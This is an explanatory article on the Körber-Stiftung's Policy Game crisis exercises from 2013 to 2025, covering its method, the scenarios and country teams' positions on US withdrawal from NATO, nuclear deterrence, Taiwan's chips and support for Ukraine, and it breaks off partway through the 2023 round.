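# The Körber Policy Game and what its crisis exercises found on security and technology

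## What is the Körber Policy Game, and how is a round run?

The Körber Policy Game is a series of closed-door crisis exercises on foreign and security policy, which the Hamburg foundation Körber-Stiftung has run since 2013. For each round, the foundation invites politicians, officials and policy experts from a handful of countries, usually to Berlin. It presents a fictional crisis set in the near future and asks participants what their own governments should do. It then publishes a short summary, called the outcome report. Most of the crises concern war, alliances or the cohesion of the European Union. No round from 2019 to 2025 was about artificial intelligence, but technology came up through chips, raw materials, cyberattacks and missile defence.

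The entrepreneur Kurt A. Körber founded Körber-Stiftung (in English, the Körber Foundation) in 1959, and it has offices in Hamburg and Berlin. *Crisis Management in Eastern Europe* (2013), the foundation's report on the first round, put its assets at 510 million euros, including all of Körber AG, a group of engineering companies with more than 9,000 employees. The foundation had about 15 million euros a year to spend, usually on its own projects.

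Körber-Stiftung's project page, *Körber Policy Game*, says the game aims to project current trends into a future scenario to better understand what the various players want and which policies are open to them. Its archive page, *Previous Körber Policy Games*, gives a more national aim, which is to produce policy options "for Germany and its partners". Consistent with that focus, Germans have taken part in every round whose teams are public, though in 2015 they shared a team with the French and the British.

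### From the scenario to the report

Körber-Stiftung's *Europe Home Alone*, the outcome report for 2022, gives the fullest account of the method. The organisers write a short- to medium-term scenario and give it to the participants on the day of the event, which presumably makes it hard for anyone to arrive with a ministry-approved position. The scenario normally has three stages, or game moves, each of which makes the crisis worse. In 2022 the moves were dated January, June and September 2025 and led from a disputed US election to a Russian landing on a Norwegian island in the Arctic.

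Participants assume that anything the organisers leave out of the scenario will continue as it was on the day they met. If the scenario doesn't mention China's economy, for instance, the teams assume that it stays on its current course. The foundation uses this rule to keep the scenario simple, and it insists that the result is not a forecast. *From Bad to Worse*, Körber-Stiftung's report for 2024, describes the developments chosen for the scenario as "plausible – not necessarily probable".

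The participants sit in country teams, which have no contact with one another during the team sessions. Each team works out its country's interests, draws up tactical and strategic recommendations, and then presents them to the whole group. Team members act as advisers to their own government rather than playing leaders such as Vladimir Putin or the German chancellor, and they recommend what they themselves consider to be in the national interest. Körber-Stiftung tries to include people with differing political views when it selects them.

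The Körber Policy Game is a tabletop exercise, a simulation in which people talk through their response to a scenario and no forces move. *The Use of Games in Strategic Foresight* (2021), from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a Berlin think tank, noted that the EU routinely used similar methods to look for its blind spots. In many war games, one side's decision changes the situation the other side faces. The organisers of the Körber game write all the moves beforehand, so a team's advice after the first move does not seem to alter the second.

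Discussions take place under the Chatham House Rule, so participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who attended. Each of the first three rounds had four teams of four to six members, or 16 to 24 people in all. The foundation describes participants by rank and country and does not publish their names, but a partial list exists for the 2013 round. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank, announced that five of its members and experts had gone to Berlin: Andrey Kortunov, Alexei Gromyko, Fyodor Lukyanov, Dmitry Suslov and Sergey Utkin. Five is about the size of a full team, and RIAC listed no government post for any of them. It mentioned diplomats, members of parliament, foreign policy experts and people from non-governmental organisations from the other three countries.

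The organisers write the outcome report afterwards, and the participants do not endorse it. The foundation repeatedly states in these reports that the analysis is the authors' own and does not necessarily reflect the participants' views.

### The rounds and their partners

In some years the foundation has worked with a think tank on the scenario or the report, sometimes on both. For the 2019 round, Douglas Barrie and James Hackett, analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, advised on the draft scenario, and the foundation and the institute together compiled Körber-Stiftung's *European Security in Crisis*. For the 2021 round, held online, Körber-Stiftung's *Escalation in the Taiwan Strait* presents a joint analysis by the foundation and the Asia-Pacific Programme at Chatham House in London. In 2022 the partner was the Atlantic Council, a Washington think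 tank, which announced the results in *Europe home alone* (2022). Jörn Fleck and Damir Marusic of the Atlantic Council helped write the outcome report. The foundation names no partner for any round before 2019, nor in its reports for 2023 (Körber-Stiftung's *Stress Test for Europe*) and 2024.

| Date | Subject | Country teams | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Ukraine between the EU and Russia | Germany, Poland, Russia, US | None named |
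| April 2014 | Armed clash between China and Japan | France, Germany, UK, US | None named |
| May 2015 | The Middle East after the Iran nuclear deal | Iran, Saudi Arabia, US; France, Germany and UK as one team | None named |
| July 2018 | Crisis in Türkiye's neighbourhood | Not given | None named |
| July 2019 | US withdrawal from NATO | France, Germany, Poland, UK, US | IISS |
| July 2020 | The EU after COVID-19 | France, Germany, Netherlands, Spain | Carnegie Europe |
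| May 2021 | Crisis in the Taiwan Strait | France, Germany, Italy, UK | Chatham House Asia-Pacific Programme |
| June 2022 | Donald Trump's return to the presidency | France, Germany, Poland, UK | Atlantic Council |
| May 2023 | Support for Ukraine in a long war | Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden | None named |
| June 2024 | Russian victory in Ukraine | France, Germany, Poland, UK | None named |
| June 2025 | Renewed war in Bosnia and Herzegovina | France, Germany, Türkiye, UK | Dimitar Bechev of Carnegie Europe |

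Körber-Stiftung offers four publications for 2013 to 2018. None is from 2016 or 2017, and it is unclear whether rounds took place in either year. In April 2026, the Bosnia round was still the newest on the project page, and the foundation does not appear to have published a report on a 2026 round.

The range of countries represented has narrowed over time. Russia had a team in 2013 and Iran had one in 2015. The United States had a team in four of the first five rounds in the table, but has had none since 2019. From 2020 on, every team has come from a European state or Türkiye. These teams advise on how to deal with the US, Russian or Chinese government without a team representing any of those governments.

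### From Ukraine in 2013 to the European Union in 2020

The 2013 round is interesting largely because a Russian team took part. In the scenario, Ukraine's economy is faltering and its government joins the economic union that Russia was building with its neighbours. Mass protests follow, and ten regions west of Kyiv declare independence. None of the four teams wanted Ukraine divided, none would risk much to win the country over, and all rejected military intervention. The Russian team proposed that, if western Ukraine broke away, Russia and the EU should both suspend all efforts to integrate the country, and the other teams broadly supported this. But the American and Polish teams were more willing than the German and Russian ones to look into the separatists' motives, and the Americans would have accepted a division after a referendum. The Germans were prepared to lend Ukraine money at short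 notice to keep it out of the Russian-led union, but recognised that the loans might help re-elect President Viktor Yanukovych.

The Russian team also ruled out a show of force by the Black Sea Fleet, which was stationed in Crimea. According to the Körber Foundation, the team added that military restraint would be difficult if the situation in Crimea escalated. Russia seized the peninsula less than a year later.

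In 2015 the rivals were Iran and Saudi Arabia, and the round had only two moves. The first dealt with the immediate consequences of an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which was still being negotiated at the time. In the second, Damascus and large parts of Lebanon fell to the jihadist groups Islamic State and the al-Nusra Front. Even then, the Iranian and Saudi teams did not cooperate or seek a serious conversation. One American remarked that Israelis and Palestinians were in touch more often. The joint European team was willing to launch airstrikes if it had regional support, but neither Iran nor Saudi Arabia would join an alliance. Körber Foundation's *Cooperation or Confrontation?* (2015) reports that the participants concluded a nuclear agreement was more likely to increase tension between the two countries than to ease it.

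The 2014 round was about a clash between China and Japan over the islands called Senkaku in Japan and Diaoyu in China. Neither country had a team, and perhaps for that reason the discussion was largely about how Western governments would deal with one another. The Germans kept asking for coordination among Germany, France and Britain (the E3). The French treated this as something of a formality, and they and the British looked to Washington instead. The Americans concentrated on their Asian allies and did not make coordination with Europe a priority. Körber Foundation's *Security in East Asia* (2014) reports that the four teams took similar positions on the crisis itself. They would avoid taking sides for as long as possible, press for an independent international inquiry into the incident, and impose no economic sanctions on either country. The US team would put American forces in Japan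 on red alert but send no reinforcements to the region.

Very little about the 2018 round is public. Instead of an outcome report, the foundation published *Does Turkey still belong to the West?*, a pair of signed essays by Andreas Nick, a Christian Democrat in the German parliament, and Taha Özhan, who until that June had chaired the Turkish parliament's foreign affairs committee. They disagree about the question itself. Nick thinks EU membership is no longer realistic and wants smaller, concrete steps, such as a wider customs union and easier visas for students and scientists. Özhan argues that the question belongs to the last century and that the West's own existence is in doubt. The essays give the two politicians' opinions, and neither describes what any team recommended.

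In the 2020 round, the foundation turned to the EU's own cohesion. *What If the EU's Economic Recovery Plan Fails?* (Fix and Kirch, 2020) describes a scenario of economic depression after the pandemic. Matteo Salvini, leader of the right-wing Lega, comes to power in Italy and wins a consultative referendum on leaving the EU. He then threatens to take Italy out unless the other members agree to transfers to Southern Europe, unlimited joint liability for national debts, and a redistribution of refugees.

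The French and Dutch teams both feared that populism would spill over into their own politics, but they drew opposite conclusions. The French team wanted to keep Italy in whatever it took, because it thought an Italian exit would end the European project. The Dutch team refused to negotiate or make any concession. It thought that rewarding Salvini would strengthen populists everywhere, and that the Netherlands leaving would do more harm than Italy leaving. The German team would make limited concessions, but would not accept joint debt unless the EU first had proper institutions to govern it. The Spanish team proposed a compromise in which the rescue fund would be larger and last longer, with strict accounting for the money.

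The scenario then had Marine Le Pen win the French presidency in 2022 and try to hollow out the EU from within by moving powers from the Commission to the member states and boycotting decisions that need unanimity. Most teams agreed to play for time by keeping her talking, and hoped she would serve only one term. Fix and Kirch, who then ran the game at the foundation, criticized this as a "worrisome preference for muddling through".

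### What the public gets: the Bosnia round of 2025

The June 2025 round dealt with a military escalation in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The country is still governed under the 1995 Dayton Agreement, which ended the Bosnian War and left it with two largely self-governing parts, one of them the Serb-dominated Republika Srpska. Körber-Stiftung's published report on the round, *Dayton Dilemma*, consists of a short introduction, an executive summary, a few quotations and six recommendations. It quotes participants without giving their names or countries. One said that "Europe is on its own in this crisis", another that Dayton "came too early and there were no winners". The 2019 and 2022 reports printed the scenario and described the positions team by team. *Dayton Dilemma* does neither, so a reader cannot tell who argued for what.

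The organisers' main military recommendation is to enlarge EUFOR, the EU's peacekeeping force in Bosnia, and give it a clearer, more forceful mandate, with rules that let it secure borders, protect civilians and stop the flow of arms. They think a violent attempt by Republika Srpska to secede would set off a chain reaction well beyond Bosnia and give Russia room to extend its influence.

They also expect that the EU's members may not agree. In that case, they write, smaller coalitions should act, such as the E3 or the Quint (the E3 plus Italy and the United States), because "coordinated action through coalitions is preferable to unified inaction". France and Germany should take the lead in seeking consensus, and the EU should be ready to suspend funds to those who stir up trouble. It should also admit Albania and Montenegro by 2030, if they meet the conditions, to show other Balkan states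 that accession is a real prospect.

Two countries outside the EU have large roles in this plan, and both had teams in the round. Türkiye contributes troops to EUFOR, opposes the secession of Republika Srpska and has ties to all sides. The organisers would like it to act as both mediator and security partner, and to use its connections to Moscow. The United Kingdom brings diplomatic and military resources and should help keep Washington aligned with a European strategy.

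The remaining advice is to uphold Dayton while preparing for its failure, to support local leaders and civil society in any peace process, and to counter Russian disinformation. Körber-Stiftung notes that the exercise took place before the removal of the Bosnian Serb leader Milorad Dodik and other events inside Bosnia.

### Terms that recur in the later rounds

Much of the discussion since 2019 has been about what the United States has promised its European allies. Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, members treat an attack on one of them as an attack on all. Each member takes the action it deems necessary, which need not include sending troops. The members must first agree that an attack has happened, which is harder when the attackers wear no insignia.

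Extended nuclear deterrence, also called a nuclear umbrella, is a nuclear state's promise to protect its allies with its own nuclear weapons. SWP, a Berlin research institute that advises the German government and parliament, describes the American version as Washington's willingness to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis to defend its European allies. The difficulty is that an adversary has to believe an American president would risk a nuclear attack on the United States to defend, say, Poland. SWP reports that some European leaders have voiced doubts about this since Donald Trump's second term began, while others maintain that the American role is beyond question. Most of those looking for a substitute look to France, and some also look to the United Kingdom.

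Strategic stability means that no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first or in racing to arm. New missiles, or the loss of defences against them, can upset it. The organisers of the 2019 round included both in their scenario, in which American missile defences are removed from Europe and Russia announces a new long-range cruise missile for its western regions.

Bilateralisation is the organisers' word for individual European states making separate security deals with the United States. In the 2022 scenario, President Trump offers such deals to Poland, the Baltic states and the United Kingdom if they join him against China.

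## What did the teams do when the United States stepped back from Europe's defence?

Three rounds dealt with the possible loss of American protection. In the 2019 scenario, the United States leaves NATO. In the 2022 scenario, it stays in the alliance but withdraws troops and offers protection in exchange for help against China. In the 2024 scenario, Russia has won its war in Ukraine, and the teams worried that Washington would settle the terms without them.

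### 2019: the United States leaves NATO

The scenario begins in February 2021. Donald Trump, newly re-elected, declares NATO obsolete and takes the United States out of it, which the treaty allows after one year's notice. All American forces are to leave Europe, along with their nuclear weapons and missile defences. Washington will give security guarantees only through deals with individual countries.

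In the scenario, an armed group backed by pro-Russian parties occupies the parliament of a NATO member in the western Balkans in May and demands that the country leave the alliance. Several dozen foreign servicemen without insignia head for the capital, and Russian warships block the ports. By November the Americans have left. Russia test-fires short-range missiles from Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, and announces it will station a cruise missile with a range of more than 4,500 kilometres in western Russia. The existing version flies about 2,500 kilometres, according to IISS's *European Integrated Air and Missile Defence* (2025).

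Most of the European teams at first waited and tried to persuade the Americans to come back. They were ready to make concessions on trade and energy that they would never have considered before. Liana Fix of Körber-Stiftung and Bastian Giegerich of the IISS, two of the outcome report's editors, concluded from this in the online magazine War on the Rocks that threatening to abandon NATO might get results. The teams turned to organising their own defence only when the crises got much worse and the American decision looked final.

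Most teams also doubted that the remaining allies could agree to invoke Article 5 over the Balkan coup. The British team wanted to start with Article 4, under which members only consult each other, because a failed attempt to invoke Article 5 would discredit it. The French team would have gone ahead with a coalition of willing countries, using special forces, a show of force at sea and in the air, and targeted sanctions. The Polish team was open to either article. The German team supported Article 5 most clearly and wanted to mobilise NATO's rapid-reaction force. It also rejected appeasement, although the British team assumed the Germans would want to talk to Moscow. Every team turned down Russia's offers of a new security treaty.

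The American team saw the coup as a European problem. It would follow Europe's lead on sanctions and consider covert CIA action, provided the Europeans did more than consult each other. Even the missile crisis would not have brought the United States straight back into NATO. According to Körber-Stiftung, the team was open to a "better deal" with interested countries if the offer covered trade as well as defence, and if the Europeans supported American policy on matters such as Iran and coordinated with Washington on China.

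The European teams disagreed about what should replace NATO. The French team considered it dead without the United States and wanted a new alliance centred on the EU, which Britain, Norway, Türkiye and other non-EU countries could join through separate agreements. The other three teams wanted to keep as much of NATO as possible, especially its command structure, and to make it possible for the Americans to return. The British team ruled out an EU army.

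The three teams had a good practical case for keeping NATO's command structure. Stewart (2026) argues in *A European Way of War Without the United States* that Europe would lose more in its ability to fight as one force than in numbers. The United States supplies much of the intelligence, many of the experienced planners and, in practice, the technical standards that let different countries' equipment work together. Without them, European headquarters would still be competent, but they would have smaller staffs and take longer to decide. If Stewart is right, the headquarters the teams kept would be considerably weaker than before.

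### A French and British nuclear umbrella

All four European teams also looked to French and British nuclear weapons. The French team would consider extending France's nuclear umbrella to other EU members, in consultation with London, but only the French president could authorise the use of French weapons. The team expected the cost to be high and Europeans to argue about who should pay.

The German team would ask both countries to protect the rest of Europe, and wanted to see what the Aachen Treaty, which France and Germany had signed earlier that year, could offer. It did not decide on German nuclear weapons, which it assumed would face strong opposition at home.

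The Polish team's first choice was to stay under the American nuclear umbrella, and its second was a French and British one. If neither was available, the team expected European states to start acquiring their own nuclear weapons. In its summary, Körber-Stiftung attributes this expectation to "some teams".

The British team was willing to work with France, which also has nuclear weapons, on a credible deterrent, but opposed any institutional link to the EU. The French team, by contrast, wanted nuclear deterrence to be part of its EU-centred alliance.

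### What Europe was missing

The loss of missile defences put the countries without nuclear weapons at the greatest risk. The outcome report includes an IISS table of the equipment that European countries would lack in a limited conventional war against another state. The purchase price of its nine items totals $220–271 billion in 2019 dollars, about two-fifths of it for long-range air defence.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In May 2025 the IISS estimated that directly replacing key parts of the American contribution would cost about $1 trillion, according to RealClearWorld's *Defending Europe Without the United States* (2025). The total includes almost $400 billion for one-off purchases, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2025), as well as support and related costs over 25 years. The table below compares some of the 2019 figures with the newer quantities,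 which come from The National for destroyers and from the Ukrainian outlet Espreso for everything else.

| Equipment | Shortfall, 2019 estimate | Purchase cost, 2019 US$ billion | Needed to replace US forces, 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range air defence | 102–120 batteries | 88–104 | 24 batteries, plus 3 THAAD or Aegis Ashore missile-defence systems |
| Main battle tanks | 2,500–3,750 | 25–38 | More than 600 |
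| Infantry fighting vehicles | 2,500–3,750 | 13–19 | 800 |
| Fighter aircraft | 264 | 25–31 | 400 |
| Destroyers | 23 | 40–46 | 20 |
| Anti-submarine aircraft | 27 | 9 | 15 |

Most of the quantities are lower in 2025, but this doesn't mean that Europe has closed the gap, because the 2025 estimate covers only what the United States would take away. The 2019 estimate covers everything Europeans would lack in a particular kind of war, including things they lacked even with American help.

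Air defence was still a problem in 2025. IISS found that European countries had capable systems but far too few of them, that they had too few missiles for a high-intensity war, and that industry could not expand production fast enough. Defence against short-range ballistic missiles, such as those Russia test-fires in the scenario, depended mostly on American-made equipment.

According to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026), NATO officials believe that the European allies and Canada have since filled almost 90% of the air-defence gap that the United States left when it reassigned some of its forces. But that figure covers only the forces reassigned so far.

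HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, disputes the thinking behind the trillion-dollar figure. It argues that Ukraine has held off Russia for more than four years without many of the American capabilities that Europe supposedly needs. This is a fair objection to replacing every American capability one for one, but it is less convincing for missile defence, because Ukraine has used American-made Patriot systems.

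### 2022: Trump returns and Russia lands on Bear Island

The next scenario on this theme came four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In it, Trump returns to office in January 2025 after a disputed election. He offers Britain a free-trade agreement, promises to support Hungary if it leaves the EU, and says he wants to lift sanctions on Russia and stop arming Ukraine. In June he restores tariffs on the EU, cuts exports of liquefied natural gas to Europe and says he will withdraw the American troops that arrived on NATO's eastern flank after February 2014. At the same time, he offers bilateral security agreements.

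On 1 October Russian troops land on uninhabited Bear Island and cut off the rest of Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. Russia says it doesn't want a war with NATO, but threatens a nuclear response to any attempt to retake the island. Norway invokes Article 5. Congress, rather than Trump, decides the American response. It authorises sending marines to mainland Norway, but rejects any American part in retaking Svalbard.

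The Polish team would have accepted a bilateral guarantee at once, even though it knew this could undermine NATO. It considered American troops in Eastern Europe indispensable and did not find French commitments or capabilities credible. It was also confident that Poland could "sweet-talk" Trump, whose return it saw as largely a continuation of traditional Republican foreign policy. Trump wanted support against China in return, and the team saw little difficulty in giving it, saying "China is not an issue for Poland. Russia is." The team suggested negotiating access to American nuclear weapons if American troops left for good.

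The French team feared this kind of deal, which it thought would damage both NATO's collective defence and the EU. But it had little to offer Poland instead. It worried that a French deterrent would be less credible than the American one, and one participant said France could not replace the United States in deterring a nuclear superpower like Russia. The French therefore wanted to "manage expectations" in the east. The British team was more willing to lead, and said Britain and France would have to fill the gap and spend more on nuclear deterrence.

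The German team proposed presenting any American guarantees to Poland and the Baltic states as part of NATO. As long as the United States had not formally left the alliance, the team argued, the other allies should act as if Article 5 and the American nuclear guarantee were intact. This fiction might keep the alliance from publicly falling apart, but it would do less to deter Russia, which would also see that the American troops had left.

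### Why Svalbard seemed manageable and Ukraine did not

All four teams would have helped Norway retake Svalbard, without the United States if necessary. Körber-Stiftung reports that they considered this manageable but were much less confident about Ukraine. The Polish and British teams promised to keep supporting Kyiv. The French and German teams doubted that Europe could replace American weapons and money, or keep up the sanctions on Russia by itself. The French team also expected the situation in Ukraine to get worse, with little that anyone could do about it.

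The difference seems to come from what each crisis demanded. Ukraine needed large amounts of weapons and money for as long as the war lasted, from countries already in economic trouble. Norway needed help with a limited operation and, as a NATO member, had a claim on its allies that Ukraine did not. Britain also had a direct interest, because Norway is a crucial supplier of its oil and gas.

Under the teams' plans for Svalbard, France would send troops if Norway asked for them. It would also station Rafale fighter jets in Finland and Sweden, at first without nuclear weapons and later in rotation with nuclear-capable jets. The French team said that Russia's nuclear threat would not deter it, although it had just doubted whether France could protect Eastern Europe. Britain would use the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of northern European countries, and offer Washington more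 help in the Indo-Pacific in return for more American involvement. Germany would contribute ground forces and join Canada and Japan in lobbying Congress to change its mind.

The teams split over whether to put pressure on Russia elsewhere. The Polish team discussed blockading Kaliningrad and even sending Polish troops into Ukraine, but did not agree on sending troops. The French team was happy for Poland to keep Russia busy in Ukraine, and the German team could not agree.

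Svalbard might not have been so manageable. Even the German team hoped for American data and logistics, which are among the things Stewart thinks Europeans would miss most. The operation also depended on Russia not carrying out its nuclear threat.

### 2024: Russia wins in Ukraine

In June 2024 the same four countries faced a decisive Russian victory. The teams found this hard to accept. All of them wanted to keep supporting Ukraine with weapons and money, even if only a "rump state" was left. The Polish team saw a Ukrainian defeat as a threat to Poland's existence.

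The teams also faced the prospect of Trump negotiating an end to the war directly with Putin. Each team wanted to prevent a deal made without its country, but Körber-Stiftung reports that they failed to produce a joint strategy. One reason was that they wanted different things from Washington. The German and Polish teams worried much more than the French team about an American withdrawal, and would concede more to prevent it. The French and British teams were more comfortable with a relationship in which each side bargains for what it wants. The British team saw itself as stuck between Europe and the United States, but also as a possible broker between them.

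The teams also had different priorities outside Europe. The French team wanted to curb Russian influence in Africa and keep a military presence there, while the German and Polish teams treated African conflicts as secondary. On Iran, the French team suggested working with Germany, Britain and possibly China to revive the nuclear agreement, while the other three teams saw a chance of common ground with Trump.

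The teams found it easier to agree about Moldova, Ukraine's small neighbour, where security was also getting worse in the scenario. All four were eventually prepared to give it substantial support, including troops as part of a multinational force. This was a bigger step than helping Norway, because NATO's treaty covers Norway but not Moldova. One participant said of Ukraine, "We did not go boldly enough, fast enough," which may explain why the teams were willing to go further this time.

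The organisers' advice on nuclear weapons was more specific than in the earlier rounds. They advised France and Britain to assess how less American cooperation, or none, would affect their nuclear programmes. They advised other European countries to talk to France and Britain about a European nuclear umbrella and to make credible contingency plans. They also suggested that Europeans consider strengthening nuclear deterrence on NATO's eastern flank, possibly with European weapons.

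### Nuclear deterrence and separate deals in the three rounds

In all three rounds, discussion of how to replace American nuclear protection turned to France and Britain. In 2019 this was one option if the United States withdrew completely, and the main obstacles were money, control and the EU's role. In 2022 the French team had more basic doubts about whether its weapons could do the job, while the German team assumed it would have to rely on them in a war with Russia. By 2024 the organisers themselves were recommending that governments start planning, but this does not show that the French or British team had become more willing to share its protection.

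Fix, who helped edit the 2019 and 2022 reports, later co-wrote *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott, 2026), which concludes that European allies are not yet prepared to take collective responsibility for nuclear deterrence. It also describes a difficulty in keeping NATO running without the Americans, as three of the teams wanted to do in 2019. NATO's top commander in Europe has always been an American, who also commands the US forces there. This double role connects the American nuclear command to NATO's nuclear planning, and a European commander could not simply take it over.

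In 2019 the Polish team was tempted by a bilateral deal with Washington, and the British team saw one as a fallback. In the 2022 scenario both teams had actual offers. The Polish team accepted, while the British team put more emphasis on working through NATO. In 2024 the organisers again warned against separate deals and told European countries to put their own cohesion first.

Their main remedy in the first two rounds was for Western Europe to reassure the countries closest to Russia with firm military commitments as well as words. This is sensible, but only part of what the Polish teams wanted. In both rounds they wanted American protection first, and in 2022 the Polish team did not consider French commitments or capabilities credible. The French team itself doubted that its deterrent could match the American one. While those doubts remain, a Polish government has an obvious reason to make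 its own arrangements with Washington.

### The Körber Strategic Stability Initiative

The foundation has run a separate project on reducing the risk of nuclear war. For a year, it and IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, regularly brought together experts from China, Russia, the United States and Europe. *Towards a Common, Peaceful and Safe Future* (Fix, Heilmeier and Kühn, 2021) sets out the group's nineteen recommendations.

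The group's definition of strategic stability includes an assured ability to retaliate and extends to space, cyber and advanced conventional weapons. Its recommendations included hotlines between the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, advance notice of missile launches, and a code of conduct against cyberattacks on nuclear early-warning and command systems. It also wanted governments to explain to each other which uses of AI in weapons they consider acceptable, because some systems could make an attack more likely or cause escalation through a technical failure. While the 2019 teams wanted more missile defence for Europe, the group wanted the United States, Russia and China to accept limits on what such defences may do, so that none of them loses the ability to strike back.

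## What have the rounds said about chips, cyberattacks and AI?

None of the known rounds took AI or any other emerging technology as its subject. Missile defence came up in 2019, the supply of computer chips in 2021, and, in 2023, the risk of cyberattacks on countries helping Ukraine. Körber-Stiftung has dealt with AI directly, but in a workshop with a different format.

### Taiwan's chips in the 2021 round

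Taiwan governs itself, but China claims it as its own territory. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips. In May 2021, French, German, Italian and British teams met online to discuss a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. In the scenario, China threatens to intervene in Taiwan amid trade tensions, and its conflict with the United States escalates. Outside the game, the Biden administration, then four months old, was already taking a tough line on China and expected Europe to join it.

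The teams were very worried about the cost to their own economies and the world's, and Körber-Stiftung singles out the semiconductor industry as vulnerable. The teams recommended finding more suppliers and surveying Europe's access to critical goods such as rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. They thought the EU and Britain could work together on this. The organisers wanted the surveys to also cover Europe's leverage over China and the likely damage from sanctions and countersanctions.

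The teams also discussed whether the contest between the United States and China for technological supremacy was in Europe's interest. The German team feared that the world would split into Chinese and American blocs, making global and regional problems harder to deal with.

All four teams preferred internationally coordinated sanctions to military action if the crisis turned violent. The German and Italian teams were the most reluctant to use force. The teams were especially cautious about involving NATO, because they thought Article 5 would not apply. But they expected a blockade of Taiwan to lead to fighting if it lasted more than a few days, which would leave very little time for sanctions to work.

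Sanctions would also threaten the trade that the teams wanted to protect. The German team suggested a European Solidarity Fund to cushion EU economies if China imposed its own sanctions. The fund might also have eased a French concern that China would exploit divisions among EU members, because it could compensate any country China singled out. But it couldn't replace missing chips, so it would help exporters more than factories waiting for parts.

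The teams disagreed about how closely to follow Washington. The British team stressed its special relationship with the United States but feared being drawn into an escalation. The French and Italian teams rejected unconditional alignment and wanted the EU to develop its own position, partly hoping to influence the Americans. The German team wanted "as much damage control as possible, and as much transatlantic solidarity as necessary". Körber-Stiftung advised Europeans to tell Washington in advance how much support, especially military, it could expect, and to plan for such a crisis together.

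The teams could not decide whether protecting Taiwan's democracy would justify military action, although they recognised that a forced change in Taiwan's status would challenge the whole American alliance system. Public opinion was one obstacle, and one participant said the "tyranny of distance" would make it very difficult for the German government to argue for direct involvement. The organisers recommended a public debate before any crisis, so that voters would at least understand why sanctions were costing them money.

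### Had European positions moved by 2025?

The Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS), a research centre in Brussels, ran its own Taiwan exercise in November 2025. *Europe's Taiwan Dilemma* (Szatkowski, Manea and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with many more actors than the Körber round. Experts from universities, think tanks and policy institutions played ten European governments, the leaders of the EU and NATO, the United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Another group played China and Russia and tried to counter the others' moves.

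Each of the three moves included separate EU and NATO sessions, quick informal talks between governments, and formal meetings to settle the EU's and NATO's positions. Unlike the Körber teams, the players in Brussels had to judge what each government would probably do rather than what it should do.

The crisis begins in October 2028, when China imposes what it calls a tax compliance regime on ships bound for Taiwan. China escalates to a naval blockade in November and to open war in March 2029, when it strikes military and energy sites in Taiwan and seizes some of its outlying islands. Russia puts pressure on NATO throughout, but the designers ruled out a full-scale Russian attack so that events in Europe would not dominate the game.

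The European players quickly agreed to challenge China at the United Nations, but economic measures divided them. The American players, with British support, proposed a tariff on Chinese goods. Spain preferred a tax on Chinese ships entering European ports. Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Romania were among those who wanted no coercive measures until the European Commission had assessed the effects on each sector. The players' main worries included chips, medicines, raw materials and ports. Körber-Stiftung had recommended doing much the same assessment before a crisis, but in the game governments were still asking for it in 2028.

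Even after war broke out, EU members accepted only narrow sanctions on critical Chinese sectors. Caution from a few countries, above all Spain and Germany, was enough to keep the sanctions narrow. Szatkowski and colleagues point out that the game included none of the more openly China-friendly governments.

Four countries appeared in both exercises:

| Country | Körber round, 2021 | CSDS exercise, 2025 |
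|---|---|---|
| France | Develop an EU position and try to influence Washington | Use EU instruments before joining US tariffs; at most a minimal presence in the Indo-Pacific |
| Germany | Very reluctant to use force; limit the damage and show solidarity where necessary | No Indo-Pacific deployment; no immediate sanctions; keep talking to Beijing |
| Italy | Very reluctant to use force; develop an EU position | No deployments outside Europe; treat China's tax as coercion, but be careful with sanctions |
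| UK | Stress the special relationship, but avoid getting caught up in an escalation | Send an aircraft carrier to the Indian Ocean; join the US counter-blockade and tariffs |

The French, German and Italian positions look much the same in 2025 as in 2021. Britain seems to have moved closer to the United States, but this may not be a real change, because different people were answering a different question. The Europeans also look more hesitant about sanctions in 2025, but this could be because the Brussels players had to adopt specific measures, while the 2021 teams only had to say they preferred sanctions to force.

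The two exercises differed most clearly in how they dealt with Russia. In 2021 the teams were undecided whether Russia would side with China or could be persuaded to mediate. In 2025, after almost four years of full-scale war in Ukraine, the CSDS designers had Russia act in parallel with China from the first move. In the game, European military planning focused mostly on Russia, and NATO refused to send forces to the Indo-Pacific.

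The main result of the CSDS exercise was a plan called the Atlantic Corridor. The American players said they needed munitions from Europe but not combat troops. The player acting as the EU's foreign policy chief then proposed a protected route across the Atlantic. European factories would use it to supply the Americans and their Asian allies, and American reinforcements could come the other way if Russia attacked. Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that industry and logistics would be Europe's main contribution to a war over Taiwan.

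The players may not have arrived at the plan independently, because the idea had also appeared in another CSDS paper that year. The plan also worked only because the scenario assumed that Europe had greatly expanded its arms production by 2029, as Szatkowski and colleagues acknowledge.

A later simulation in Seoul, organised by the European Values Center for Security Policy, was less encouraging. The Washington Times (2026) reported that, judging by this war game, the United States might not be able to rely on Europe or South Korea in a Taiwan crisis. In the simulation's scenarios, China and Russia pressured Taiwan and EU and NATO countries without starting an open war. The CSDS players were also most hesitant during pressure short of war.

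### Cyberattacks and arms production in the 2023 round

The May 2023 round was about how to keep supporting Ukraine in a long war, with less American help and a European public growing tired of the cost. The German, Italian, Polish and Swedish teams all promised to continue, but "some for as long as possible, others for as long as necessary", as Körber-Stiftung puts it.

The Italian team was the most doubtful. It saw limits to what Italy could afford, tried to accommodate sceptical voters, and did not think Ukraine could keep defending itself without the United States. The Polish and Swedish teams could count on voters who supported a firm line against Russia. The German team thought its government would have to work to keep public support.

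The teams also disagreed about how much EU unity mattered. The Polish team cared more about NATO's ability to act and would have gone ahead with a smaller coalition if necessary. The other three considered unity essential. The German and Italian teams would have used both rewards and penalties to get reluctant members to go along, while the Swedish team relied mainly on pressure.

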